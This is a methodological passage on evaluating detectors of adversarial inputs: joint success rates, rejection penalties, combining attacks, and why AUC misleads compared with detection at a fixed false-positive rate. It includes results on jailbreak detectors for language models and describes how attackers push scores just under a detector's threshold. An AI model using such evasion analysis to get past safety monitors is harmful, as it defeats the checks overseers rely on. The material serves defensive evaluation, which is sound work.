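All these measures assume that the correct label for x is still correct for x′. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) questioned this assumption for a capsule-based detector by asking people to label altered images that had fooled the classifier and escaped detection. People frequently chose the same label as the classifier. If an altered 3 now looks like an 8, the classifier is hardly wrong to label it an 8. Their budget on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, was 16/255, twice the usual budget on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who finds such images should still publish the full undetected rate and report the human labels separately, because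 removing doubtful cases by hand would make the result hard to compare or check.

### Whether rejecting a barely altered input is an error

Robust risk with detection counts rejecting a clean image as a failure, but rejecting the same image after a change too small to see as a success. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that rejections cause problems. If a self-driving car's software rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the car may be unable to choose a response and a person may have to step in.

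The effect appears with CCAT on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean test images, and its robust risk with detection was 24.5%, a good result. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02 could make CCAT reject the image.

Chen and colleagues therefore add a parameter α, between 0 and 1, that sets how large a change must be before rejection becomes acceptable. An input counts as a failure if either of these is true:

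- some version within distance αε of x gets a wrong label or a rejection
- some version within distance ε of x gets a wrong label and the detector accepts it.

At α = 0, rejection counts as an error only for the clean image, and the measure is Tramèr's. At α = 1, rejecting any image within the perturbation budget is an error, and the measure becomes the ordinary robust error used for classifiers without a detector. The error never falls as α increases. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the error over the whole range of α.

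| System on MNIST, L∞ budget 0.4 | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 24.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues' method with adversarial training | 9.6% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

Their own method rejects an image if a small further change would alter the classifier's label. It does well at small α because it mostly rejects larger alterations, and it does worse when those rejections are also penalized. In one comparison, with a budget ε of 0.3, they set the penalty for rejecting an image altered by distance r to (1 − r/ε)², so a rejection at half the budget counted as a quarter of a full error. A classifier trained with a variant of adversarial training had a loss of 0.075 with a simple confidence threshold and 0.130 with their method. With no penalty for rejecting altered images, the losses were 0.060 and 0.042 respectively, so their method did better.

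Small values of α can correspond to changes too small for an 8-bit image file to store. With a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, α = 0.05 and α = 0.1 correspond to changes of 0.4/255 and 0.8/255, so results at these values apply only to an attacker who can pass unrounded numbers to the network. CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 rises from 72.3% at α = 0 to 100% at α = 0.05, but this alone does not show that a user uploading a picture would have trouble.

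Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, avoid this difficulty with a test that adds random noise of size 1/255 to CIFAR-10 images, with no attacker involved. CCAT rejected 78.6% of the noisy images, while an ordinary classifier labelled 92.4% of them correctly. They suggest that slight dirt on a camera could have a similar effect.

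They also consider an attacker who wants rejections. Their maximum percentage rejection is the share of images for which at least one attack causes a rejection. It was 100% for CCAT on CIFAR-10 and about 44% for three adversarially trained classifiers with confidence thresholds.

A high figure can be appropriate. Addepalli and colleagues accept that a pure detector should ideally reject every adversarial image, and a tool for spotting tampered photographs is meant to reject them. The choice of α depends on what follows a rejection. α = 0 may be reasonable if a clerk looks at the image a minute later, but if a car has to brake, αε should at least cover changes from ordinary handling, such as sensor noise and file compression.

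Testing with α above 0 requires a second search, because an attack designed to get past the detector searches for accepted images and rarely finds rejected ones. Chen and colleagues run one set of attacks within αε to find images that are rejected or misclassified, and another within ε to find misclassified images that the detector accepts.

### Combining several attacks

Evaluators usually run more than one attack and have to combine the results into one number. Suppose three attacks each fool both the classifier and the detector on 100 of 1,000 images. If they succeed on the same 100 images, 10% of the images are vulnerable. If they succeed on entirely different images, 30% are. The average success rate is 10% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a detector with one weakness from a detector with three.

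The remedy is to take the worst outcome for each image, counting the attacker as successful if any single attack both fools the classifier and gets past the detector. Stutz and colleagues did this on SVHN with seven attacks and 84 restarts, which repeat an attack from different starting points.

| Robust error on SVHN, L∞ budget 0.03 | Best single restart | Second best | Worst outcome per image |
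|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 52.1% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| CCAT | 23.6% | 13.7% | 39.1% |

One good run broke nearly every image that any run could break on the adversarially trained network, but different runs broke different images on CCAT, so even the best single run missed a large part of them. Using only that run would have put CCAT 28.5 percentage points ahead. Counting an image as broken if any run broke it reduced the lead to 16.9 points.

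Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, apply the same rule to the detection rate. A detector gets credit for an image only if it catches every attacked version that fools the classifier. They varied the objective the attack maximizes. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, measures the classifier's error. Maximizing Gini impurity pushes the image towards where the classifier is least certain. The other two measure how far the classifier's output has moved.

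The results below are for attacks on CIFAR-10 under an L1 limit, which caps the total size of the changes to an image. Each figure is the share of clean images that a detector must reject to catch 95% of the adversarial examples, so lower is better. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs for an image and for simplified copies of it. LID uses the geometry of the network's internal responses.

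| Attack objective | Feature squeezing | LID |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 25.1% | 82.1% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 24.9% | 82.9% |
| Gini impurity | 67.6% | 49.9% |
| Fisher-Rao distance | 24.6% | 83.7% |
| Average of the four | 35.6% | 74.7% |
| All four combined by MEAD's rule | 64.8% | 95.4% |

Feature squeezing did worst against the objective that LID handled best. A study that used only cross-entropy would have made feature squeezing look far better than it is.

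One pair of figures looks impossible: feature squeezing does slightly worse against Gini impurity alone, at 67.6%, than against all four objectives together. The explanation lies in the denominator again. Granese and colleagues discard an attacked image that fails to fool the classifier. If the Gini version of an image fails but the detector catches the other three versions, the image disappears from the Gini result but counts as a success for the detector in the combined one. Keeping every correctly labelled clean image in the denominator prevents this, because adding an attack can then never lower the joint success rate. (Their printed formula also differs from their description: it counts an image as detected only if every attack fooled the classifier. The description, which ignores failed attacks, is the version to follow.)

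Addepalli and colleagues' results show how much a changing denominator can matter. They run six attacks on CIFAR-10 and count the images that the system always accepts and labels correctly, and the images that it accepts and mislabels at least once. They define robust accuracy as the first count divided by the sum of the two.

| System | Always accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong at least once | Robust accuracy on accepted images |
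|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 43.99% | 42.00% | 51.15% |
| CCAT | 0% | 8.52% | 0% |

CCAT has by far the lower joint success rate but also the worst possible accuracy, because for every image, at least one attack gets it rejected or mislabelled. Neither number alone describes CCAT fairly. The joint success rate of 8.52% is probably much too low. Chen and colleagues used attacks designed for each defence and measured a robust risk with detection of 72.3% for CCAT at the same budget. Their figure includes failures on clean images and comes from a different threshold, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Taking the worst result from six attacks helps little if all six are poorly suited to the detector.

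The per-image rule, which counts a success if any attack on an image fools both classifier and detector, fits a perfect-knowledge attacker, who can try every attack on a private copy of the system and submit one that works. A zero-knowledge attacker can check which versions fool the classifier but not which ones get past the detector. For that attacker, the per-image result applies if they submit every version, and the success rate of a single attack applies if they submit one.

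Detectors that make new random draws on each attempt need a further check. If such a detector has a 5% chance of missing any given attempt, the probability of at least one miss in 84 attempts on one image is 1 − 0.95⁸⁴, or about 99%. That miss counts as a real success if the attacker may submit 84 times. If the attacker may submit only once, the evaluator should first choose the best version of each image, then score it again with new random draws and report the average.

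### What to report

The main result should be the joint success rate over correctly labelled clean images, with the worst outcome for each image and a false-positive rate fixed beforehand. The paper should state the perturbation budget, whether the attack was targeted and which attacks it combined. It should also give:

- the share of images on which the classifier was fooled, and the detection rate over those images, for each attack separately
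- the share of clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly
- the robust risk with detection over the whole test set, with the counts behind it
- the error at one stated α above 0, if rejections are costly in the intended use.

For attack B, most of this fits into a short paragraph:

> The classifier labels 1,000 of our 1,100 clean test images correctly. At a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, the complete system accepts and correctly labels 950. Our untargeted attack fools the classifier on 500 of the 1,000, and the detector rejects 200 of those. The attack therefore fools both on 300 images, a joint success rate of 30%. If we also count clean errors and clean rejections as failures, the system fails on 440 of the 1,100 images, a robust risk with detection of 40%.

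## Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate compared with the area under the ROC curve

A joint success rate describes a system at one threshold. Many papers on detectors choose no threshold and instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC, also called AUROC or ROC-AUC). In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures the detection of adversarial examples only by AUC, which is 0.982 for PGD and 0.880 for fast gradient sign. Even with AUCs this high, the detector could catch most attacks or none of them while rejecting 1% of clean inputs.

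### What the AUC averages

Besides being the probability that a random adversarial example outscores a random clean input, the AUC is an average of detection rates. Suppose someone picks a clean input at random and sets the threshold at its score. The false-positive rate is then equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, and the detection rate is the chance that an adversarial example scores above that clean input. If T(f) is the detection rate at false-positive rate f, then

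AUC = ∫₀¹ T(f) df.

The AUC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates, weighted equally. False-positive rates up to 1% make up a hundredth of the range, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUC. The detection rate never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so false-positive rates above 50% contribute at least half of any detector's AUC, even though a system operating at those rates would reject most inputs from honest users.

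### How little the AUC fixes

Suppose a detector catches a share t of the attacks at a false-positive rate of a. To the left of a, its curve lies somewhere between 0 and t. To the right, it lies between t and 1. The smallest possible area is therefore t(1 − a), and the largest is ta + (1 − a), which gives

t(1 − a) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − a(1 − t).

With t = 0 and a = 0.01, the upper limit on the AUC is 0.99, so a detector can have an AUC of almost 0.99 and catch nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. For example, if 11 of 1,000 clean images score above every adversarial example and the other 989 score below every one, the AUC is 0.989. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector rejects ten clean images and catches no attacks. It can catch them all only if the threshold is lowered to reject an 11th clean image.

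Rearranging the inequality gives the range of detection rates that a published AUC allows:

1 − (1 − AUC)/a ≤ t ≤ AUC/(1 − a),

with anything below 0 read as 0 and anything above 1 read as 1.

| AUC | Lowest possible detection rate at 1% FPR | Detection rate at 1% FPR with bell-shaped scores | Highest possible detection rate at 1% FPR | Lowest possible detection rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
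| 0.90 | 0% | 30% | 91% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 50% | 96% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 0% | 72% | 99% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 83% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.995 | 50% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The AUC of 0.982 for PGD implies a detection rate of at least 64% at a 5% false-positive rate, but no minimum above zero at a 1% rate. The AUC of 0.880 for fast gradient sign is consistent with a detection rate of zero at both false-positive rates.

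The middle column assumes that clean and adversarial scores both follow bell curves of the same width. The AUC then determines the whole ROC curve:

t = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − a)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A reader who takes an AUC of 0.95 as a sign of a useful detector is probably assuming something of this kind. But an attacker chooses the adversarial scores, at least in part, and has no reason to arrange them in a bell curve.

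### Two detectors that the AUC puts in the wrong order

An all-or-nothing detector that catches no attacks until its false-positive rate reaches 5%, and every attack after that, has an AUC of 0.95. A partial detector catches 60% of attacks without rejecting any clean inputs, and its detection rate then rises linearly to 100% as its false-positive rate rises to 100%. Its AUC is 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80.

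| False-positive rate | All-or-nothing detector | Partial detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 60.0% |
| 1% | 0% | 60.4% |
| 4% | 0% | 61.6% |
| 6% | 100% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.0% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The all-or-nothing detector scores 5% of clean inputs as more suspicious than any attack, perhaps because those images are blurred or badly lit. The partial detector scores 60% of attacks as more suspicious than every clean input, but it can't distinguish the other 40% from clean inputs. A designer who can tolerate a 6% false-positive rate should choose the all-or-nothing detector, but if the limit is 1%, the partial detector is the better choice despite its much lower AUC.

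Real detectors can behave much like the all-or-nothing one. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce something it would normally refuse. On the model Mistral, the detector MTK had an AUC of 0.981 against a family of jailbreaks that end in an adversarial string of text. It caught all of them when the threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate, but only 0.2% when it was set for 1%.

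On another model, Llama-3, MTK's AUC against the same family was 0.918. If the scores were bell-shaped, that AUC would correspond to a detection rate of about 63% at a 5% false-positive rate, but the detector caught 0.2% of the attack prompts. On Llama-2, its detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attackers in these tests only submitted prompts of published types and did not try to evade the detector.

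### A detector reported both ways

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report both the AUC and the detection rates for an image detector under attacks aimed at it. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The detector score is one minus the probability the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels an image "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97.

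The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. At each training step, an attack alters images to make the classifier give a chosen wrong label, to make the verifier miss the right label, and to make the classifier's internal response resemble its usual response to the wrong class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call that usual response the class's activation signature. The verifier learns to give the original label for the altered images while staying close to the classifier's output on clean ones. In use, each predicted label has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images. On test images, the overall false-positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

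All four test attacks are designed to fool the classifier and the verifier together. PGD was also used in training. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. AA+Refine starts from the output of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and continues with PGD against the detector. These three stay within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The fourth resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack and has an L2 budget of 3.0.

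For each test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 examples that made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label. Their bypass rate is the share of these that the detector accepts. Because the attacks produced the chosen label at least 96.4% of the time, the bypass rate is only slightly higher than the joint success rate. The figures below are averages over three training runs. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

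| Dataset and attack | AUC | Detected at 1% FPR | Detected at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attack | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, PGD | 0.808 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN, L2 attack | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.799 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10, L2 attack | 0.879 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

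The table leaves out APGD and AA+Refine, whose AUCs were within 0.004 of PGD's on every dataset.

On SVHN, the L2 attack lowers the AUC from 0.81 to 0.72, which looks like a moderate loss. The detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate falls from 41.7% to 2.4%, less than the 5% that random rejection would catch. The bypass rate of 94.5% implies a slightly higher detection rate, 5.5%. The difference probably comes from the separate thresholds for each label. The detector also rejected 5.1% of the clean images, so it was still hardly better than random rejection.

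An AUC of 0.72 is possible because the detection rate averages about 75% over false-positive rates from 5% to 100%. A typical attacked image looks more suspicious than a typical clean one, but less so than the most suspicious 5% of clean images. This doesn't help a designer who wants to keep at least 95% of honest users.

The bell-curve formula predicts 20% detection for this case at a 5% false-positive rate, which is too high. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false-positive rate, it predicts only 12% detection, but the detector caught 21.5%. Estimating the detection rate from the AUC can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is.

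The AUC may also improve without any change in the number of successful attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a version of the verifier without activation signatures. In a paired comparison on SVHN, this raised the AUC under the L2 attack from 0.705 to 0.738, while the bypass rate stayed at about 95%.

The verifier may have failed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN partly because the L2 attack was stronger, not only because it was unfamiliar. Changing every number in a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, so the L2 attack's budget of 3.0 allowed a larger total change than any of the L∞ attacks could make.

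### What the AUC is good for

The AUC does not depend on a threshold, and a badly chosen threshold can make a good detection score look useless. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) trained a detector on fast gradient sign attacks and tested it on a weak form of PGD. Its accuracy was 50.4%, about the same as guessing, but its AUC was 0.999.

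The detector gave each input a probability of being adversarial and rejected those above 0.5. Almost no input of either kind scored that high. But about 99% of the clean inputs it accepted scored below 0.001, and over 99% of the adversarial examples it missed scored above 0.001. Moving the threshold to 0.001 would have made the detector more than 99% accurate. Sterneck and colleagues therefore argue that the AUC is a more comprehensive measure than accuracy.

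The example is a strong argument against a default threshold of 0.5, but not against a fixed false-positive rate. An evaluator who sets the threshold from scores on clean inputs would also have found the better threshold. By the bounds above, an AUC of 0.999 means the detector catches at least 90% of these attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

The AUC is more useful when nobody knows yet where a detector will be deployed. A researcher choosing between two detection scores may then have no reason to prefer a false-positive rate of 1% to one of 5%, and the AUC gives a quick comparison. It also uses every clean image's score, whereas the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 clean images depends on only about ten of them. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results on CIFAR-10 under PGD, the AUC varied less between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points around a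 mean of 79.1, compared with 5.6 points around a mean of 38.8 for the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate.

Alongside detection rates, the AUC can help explain why a detector fails. Tehabsim and colleagues separate ranking failures from operating-point failures. In a ranking failure, the score does not rank attacks above clean inputs, so the designer needs a different score. In an operating-point failure, the AUC is high but the attacks score just below the threshold. MTK on Llama-3 is an example, with an AUC of 0.918 and a detection rate of 0.2%. In that case, the designer might examine the few highest-scoring clean inputs to find out why they score so high. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore keep the AUC as a complementary measure, but base their security claims on detection rates.

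### Why a fixed false-positive rate suits a detector better

A deployed detector has one operating point, but its AUC also covers many that its owner would never choose. Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that every paper report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, so that readers can compare detectors.

Stutz and colleagues leave the AUC out of their main results because they care only about thresholds that reject very few clean inputs. They treat clean inputs as the positives, which reverses the usual labels. Their "99% true-positive rate" is therefore a 1% false-positive rate in this report's terms, and their "false-positive rate" is the share of successful attacks that the system accepts. Swapping the labels doesn't change the AUC.

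An appendix to the CCAT paper gives AUCs, which rank the versions of the method quite differently from the error rates. In CCAT, the setting ρ controls how fast the network's confidence should fall as the alteration grows. These results are for SVHN at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Version | AUC | Confidence-thresholded robust error |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT, ρ = 1 | 0.74 | 43.0% |
| CCAT, ρ = 4 | 0.68 | 35.8% |
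| CCAT, ρ = 6 | 0.64 | 32.8% |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 54.9% |

Stutz and colleagues tried seven versions. The one with the highest AUC has the second-highest error, and the one with the lowest error has the second-lowest AUC. One likely reason is that the AUC averages over irrelevant thresholds. Another is that it includes only attacks that fooled the classifier, so a version that is harder to fool does not score higher for it. Without a threshold, the robust error was 82.4% for ρ = 1 and 72.1% for ρ = 6.

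Privacy researchers have had the same argument about membership inference, guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examined a simple method that guesses "yes" when the model's error on the example is low. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right about 60% of the time. But it identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. An older method that makes confident guesses only about unusual examples was right 53.5% of the time but found 2.2% of the members at the same 0.1% rate. *ImpMIA* (2025) compared two methods with AUCs of about 0.81, one of which fails at low false-positive rates.

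Only part of this argument applies to adversarial examples. The objection to averaging over false-positive rates that make the result useless to whoever relies on it still holds. But a method that confidently identifies 2% of the people in a medical dataset can be a serious threat, because identifying even a few of them does harm, while a detector that confidently catches 2% of attacks is nearly worthless, because the attacker can use the other 98%.

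A detection rate can also mislead if it was measured at an unacceptably high false-positive rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a detection rate of at least 98.8% with a false-positive rate of up to 55% for one set of tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At 55%, the detector would reject more than half of all legitimate inputs.

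### An AUC below 0.5

In ordinary classification, an AUC well below 0.5 often results from a mistake such as a reversed sign, and negating the score fixes it. When an attack targets the detector, an AUC this low usually means the attacker has made adversarial examples look less suspicious than clean inputs. An AUC of 0 means every adversarial example scores below every clean input.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simpler detectors in this way, using each detector's own score. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the probability of the classifier's top label. The energy score uses all of the classifier's raw outputs. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the classifier's internal response is from its typical response, and the activation detector is a small classifier trained on those internal responses. The detectors' results on STL-10 were as follows.

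| Detector | AUC | Detected at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.799 | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| Activation detector | 0.370 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.118 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| MSP | 0.016 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 0.012 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Across all three datasets, the simpler detectors had AUCs between 0.006 and 0.370, and each missed at least 97% of the attacks. On STL-10, the activation detector's AUC was about thirty times the energy detector's, but both missed nearly all the attacks, so ranking them by AUC would be pointless.

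The AUC depends heavily on when the attack stops. Suppose a threshold rejects 5% of clean inputs. If the attacker lowers each image's score until it is just under the threshold, the attacked images still score higher than almost 95% of clean inputs. The AUC is about 0.95, yet the detector catches none of the attacked images. If the attacker lowers the scores below those of every clean input, the AUC is 0, and the detector still catches none. An evaluator who plots a whole ROC curve should therefore make the attack lower the score as far as it can, or rerun it for each threshold. Otherwise, if the attack stops just under one threshold, the curve will make it look as if a slightly stricter threshold would solve the problem.

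Reversing the score rarely helps against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker can aim for high scores if the designer starts to reject low ones, or for the middle, where most clean inputs are, if the designer rejects both extremes.

Normally trained networks show the same reversal. Stutz and colleagues' attack raises the network's confidence in a wrong label. The AUCs for these networks were 0.17 on SVHN and 0.20 on CIFAR-10 because successful attacks tended to get higher confidence than clean images.

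A very low AUC can also occur when the attacker ignores the detector. Sterneck and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, using adversarial images made to fool a different network. The AUC was 0 for the two strongest attacks. At its threshold, the detector rejected nearly all clean images and about three quarters of the adversarial ones. The attacker had not tried to manipulate the detector's scores, so the cause must lie in the detector or the data. An evaluator should find that cause before drawing conclusions about security.

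Some benchmarks measure attacks by how much they reduce the AUC. *RAID* (2025), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, defines an attack's success rate as the percentage fall in the AUC. An attack that reduces a perfect detector to random guessing therefore has a success rate of only 50%. This rate is not the share of attacks that succeeded, so it is not comparable with a joint success rate.

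### Accuracy, F1 and partial AUC

Accuracy depends on the threshold and the mix of clean and adversarial inputs. Papers often set both by convention, using a threshold of 0.5 and equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean inputs accepted, removes the effect of the mix. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends balanced accuracy when false alarms and misses are about equally harmful, and detection at a low false-positive rate when false alarms are much more harmful.

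The F1 score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of rejected inputs that really are adversarial:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

Precision, and therefore the F1 score, depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and rejects 5% of clean inputs. On 1,000 attacks and 1,000 clean inputs, it rejects 900 attacks and 50 clean inputs, and its F1 score is 0.92. A program that rejects everything scores 0.67 on the same set. On ten attacks and 10,000 clean inputs, the detector rejects nine attacks and 500 clean inputs, and its F1 score is 0.03. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on a service where attacks are rare. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, also depends on the mixture.

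Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average detection rate over the range. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, argues that this is more stable than the detection rate at a single point. Up to a 5% false-positive rate, the all-or-nothing detector averages 0% and the partial detector 61%, which correctly ranks the partial detector higher for a designer who needs few false positives. Up to 10%, they average 50% and 62%, so the choice of limit matters a lot. Authors should also state how they scaled the area, because some software rescales it so that random guessing scores 0.5, which turns the partial detector's 61% into 0.80.

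An evaluation can instead fix the detection rate and report the false-positive rate. To catch 95% of attacks, the all-or-nothing detector must reject 5% of clean inputs and the partial detector 87.5%. This measure suits an owner who must avoid missing attacks and can have a person review rejected inputs. The paper *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports both this measure and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, along with accuracy, F1 and AUC. Reporting the full list is helpful because readers can't calculate a missing detection rate from the other numbers, and they can ignore the less useful ones.

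### A set of numbers to publish

Besides the joint success rate and the share of attacks that fooled the classifier, a paper on a detector should give, for each attack separately:

- the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and at the rate intended for use if that is different, over attacks that fooled the classifier
- the ROC curve, with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic axis
- the AUC, as a secondary figure.

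Carlini and colleagues recommend a logarithmic axis for the false-positive rate in their work on membership inference. On a linear axis ten centimetres long, all false-positive rates up to 1% fit into one millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%.

Evaluations should report results for each attack family separately because an average can hide a near-total failure on one of them. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK on Llama-3 had a mean AUC of 0.962 across twelve families of jailbreaks, and a mean detection rate of 74% at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. But it caught 0.2% of the jailbreaks in one family, and an attacker who knew this would use only that family.

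## Choosing the false-positive rate and checking that it holds

A detector that rejects 1% of clean inputs might suit a service that handles a hundred images a day, but at a million images a day it would reject 10,000 clean ones. The designer therefore has to choose an acceptable false-positive rate based on the intended use, then check that the finished detector does not exceed it.

### Why rare attacks call for a low rate

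Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector rejects 90 adversarial examples and about 50,000 clean inputs, so its precision (the fraction of rejected inputs that are adversarial) is 0.18%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it rejects about 1,000 clean inputs, and its precision is 8%.

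If π is the share of all inputs that are adversarial, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When attacks are rare, improving the detection rate barely raises precision. At a 5% false-positive rate, catching all 100 attacks would raise precision only from 0.18% to 0.20%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a small network that each day writes a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a program that detected every intrusion would need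 a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 0.1%, only about 2% would be real.

Axelsson also considered how many false alarms people will tolerate. No one had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

That limit matters less for a detector that rejects images automatically, because no operator has to read the alarms. Its mistakes instead affect the users whose images it wrongly rejects, so the number of false positives matters more than the precision. The share of attacks, π, is also a guess, and an attacker can change it quickly, so it makes sense to calculate precision for several values of π.

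### Working out a budget

Each cost of a rejection gives its own upper limit on the false-positive rate:

- **Staff time.** If five people can each check 200 rejected images a day, they can handle 1,000. With a million inputs a day, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.1%.
- **Precision.** To reach a precision p, the rate must be at most πt(1 − p) / ((1 − π)p). In the example above, making half of all alarms real requires a rate of 0.009%, or one clean input in about 11,000.
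- **Inconvenience to users.** Someone who sends m clean images has a 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ chance of at least one rejection, if the rejections are independent. Keeping this below 5% for 20 images requires a rate of at most 0.26%.

The false-positive budget is the lowest limit that applies. If the detector catches too few attacks at that rate, it does not suit the application, and raising the budget only shifts the burden to honest users by flagging more of their inputs.

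A designer who can estimate the harm from each kind of error can instead choose the false-positive rate by weighing the two. Suppose a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 rejected clean inputs. In the example, raising the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points rejects another 1,000 clean inputs, so it is worthwhile only if the detector catches at least one more of the 100 attacks.

### The rates that papers use

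Published evaluations use false-positive rates that differ by up to a hundredfold. Yoo, Jang and colleagues allow 10% in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), but they say that the rate should depend on the application and that later work should set a stricter standard. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran feature squeezing at 5% in their comparison of image detectors. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets a target of 2% for SAEgis, a detector for models that answer questions about pictures.

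*MagNet* (2017) presents a detector that reconstructs each image and rejects it if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. On MNIST, each of its component detectors may reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images. Aldahdooh and colleagues later tested the same detector on MNIST at a 1% false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Example | Clean inputs rejected per million | Chance that a user with 20 clean images has at least one rejected |
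|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yoo and colleagues | 100,000 | 88% |
| 5% | Aldahdooh and colleagues, feature squeezing | 50,000 | 64% |
| 2% | SAEgis | 20,000 | 33% |
| 1% | Aldahdooh and colleagues, MagNet on MNIST | 10,000 | 18% |
| 0.1% | *MagNet*, each component on MNIST | 1,000 | 2% |

A system with several component detectors can exceed the false-positive rate set for each one. On CIFAR-10, MagNet has one component set to 0.5% and two set to 1%. If the system rejects any image that at least one component rejects, its total rate on the validation images could be as high as 2.5%.

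The choice of rate can also change which detector looks useful. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested several detectors at target false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack on one CIFAR-10 classifier, MagNet caught 26.4%, 28.6% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples, so it would look strong in a paper that used only the 10% rate but poor at 5%. However, these rates are only targets, and the researchers mention that MagNet's high detection rates on this classifier came with high false-positive rates on the test images.

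### Setting the threshold

A designer can set the threshold without any adversarial examples:

1. Divide the clean data into three parts: one to train the detector, one to set the threshold and one to measure the false-positive rate.
2. Finish the detector, including any preprocessing of the images, and use it to score the n images in the second part.
3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest. For a target rate α, set the threshold τ to the score in position k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.
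4. Without changing τ, score the third part and count the rejections.
5. Run the attacks against the system with the same τ.

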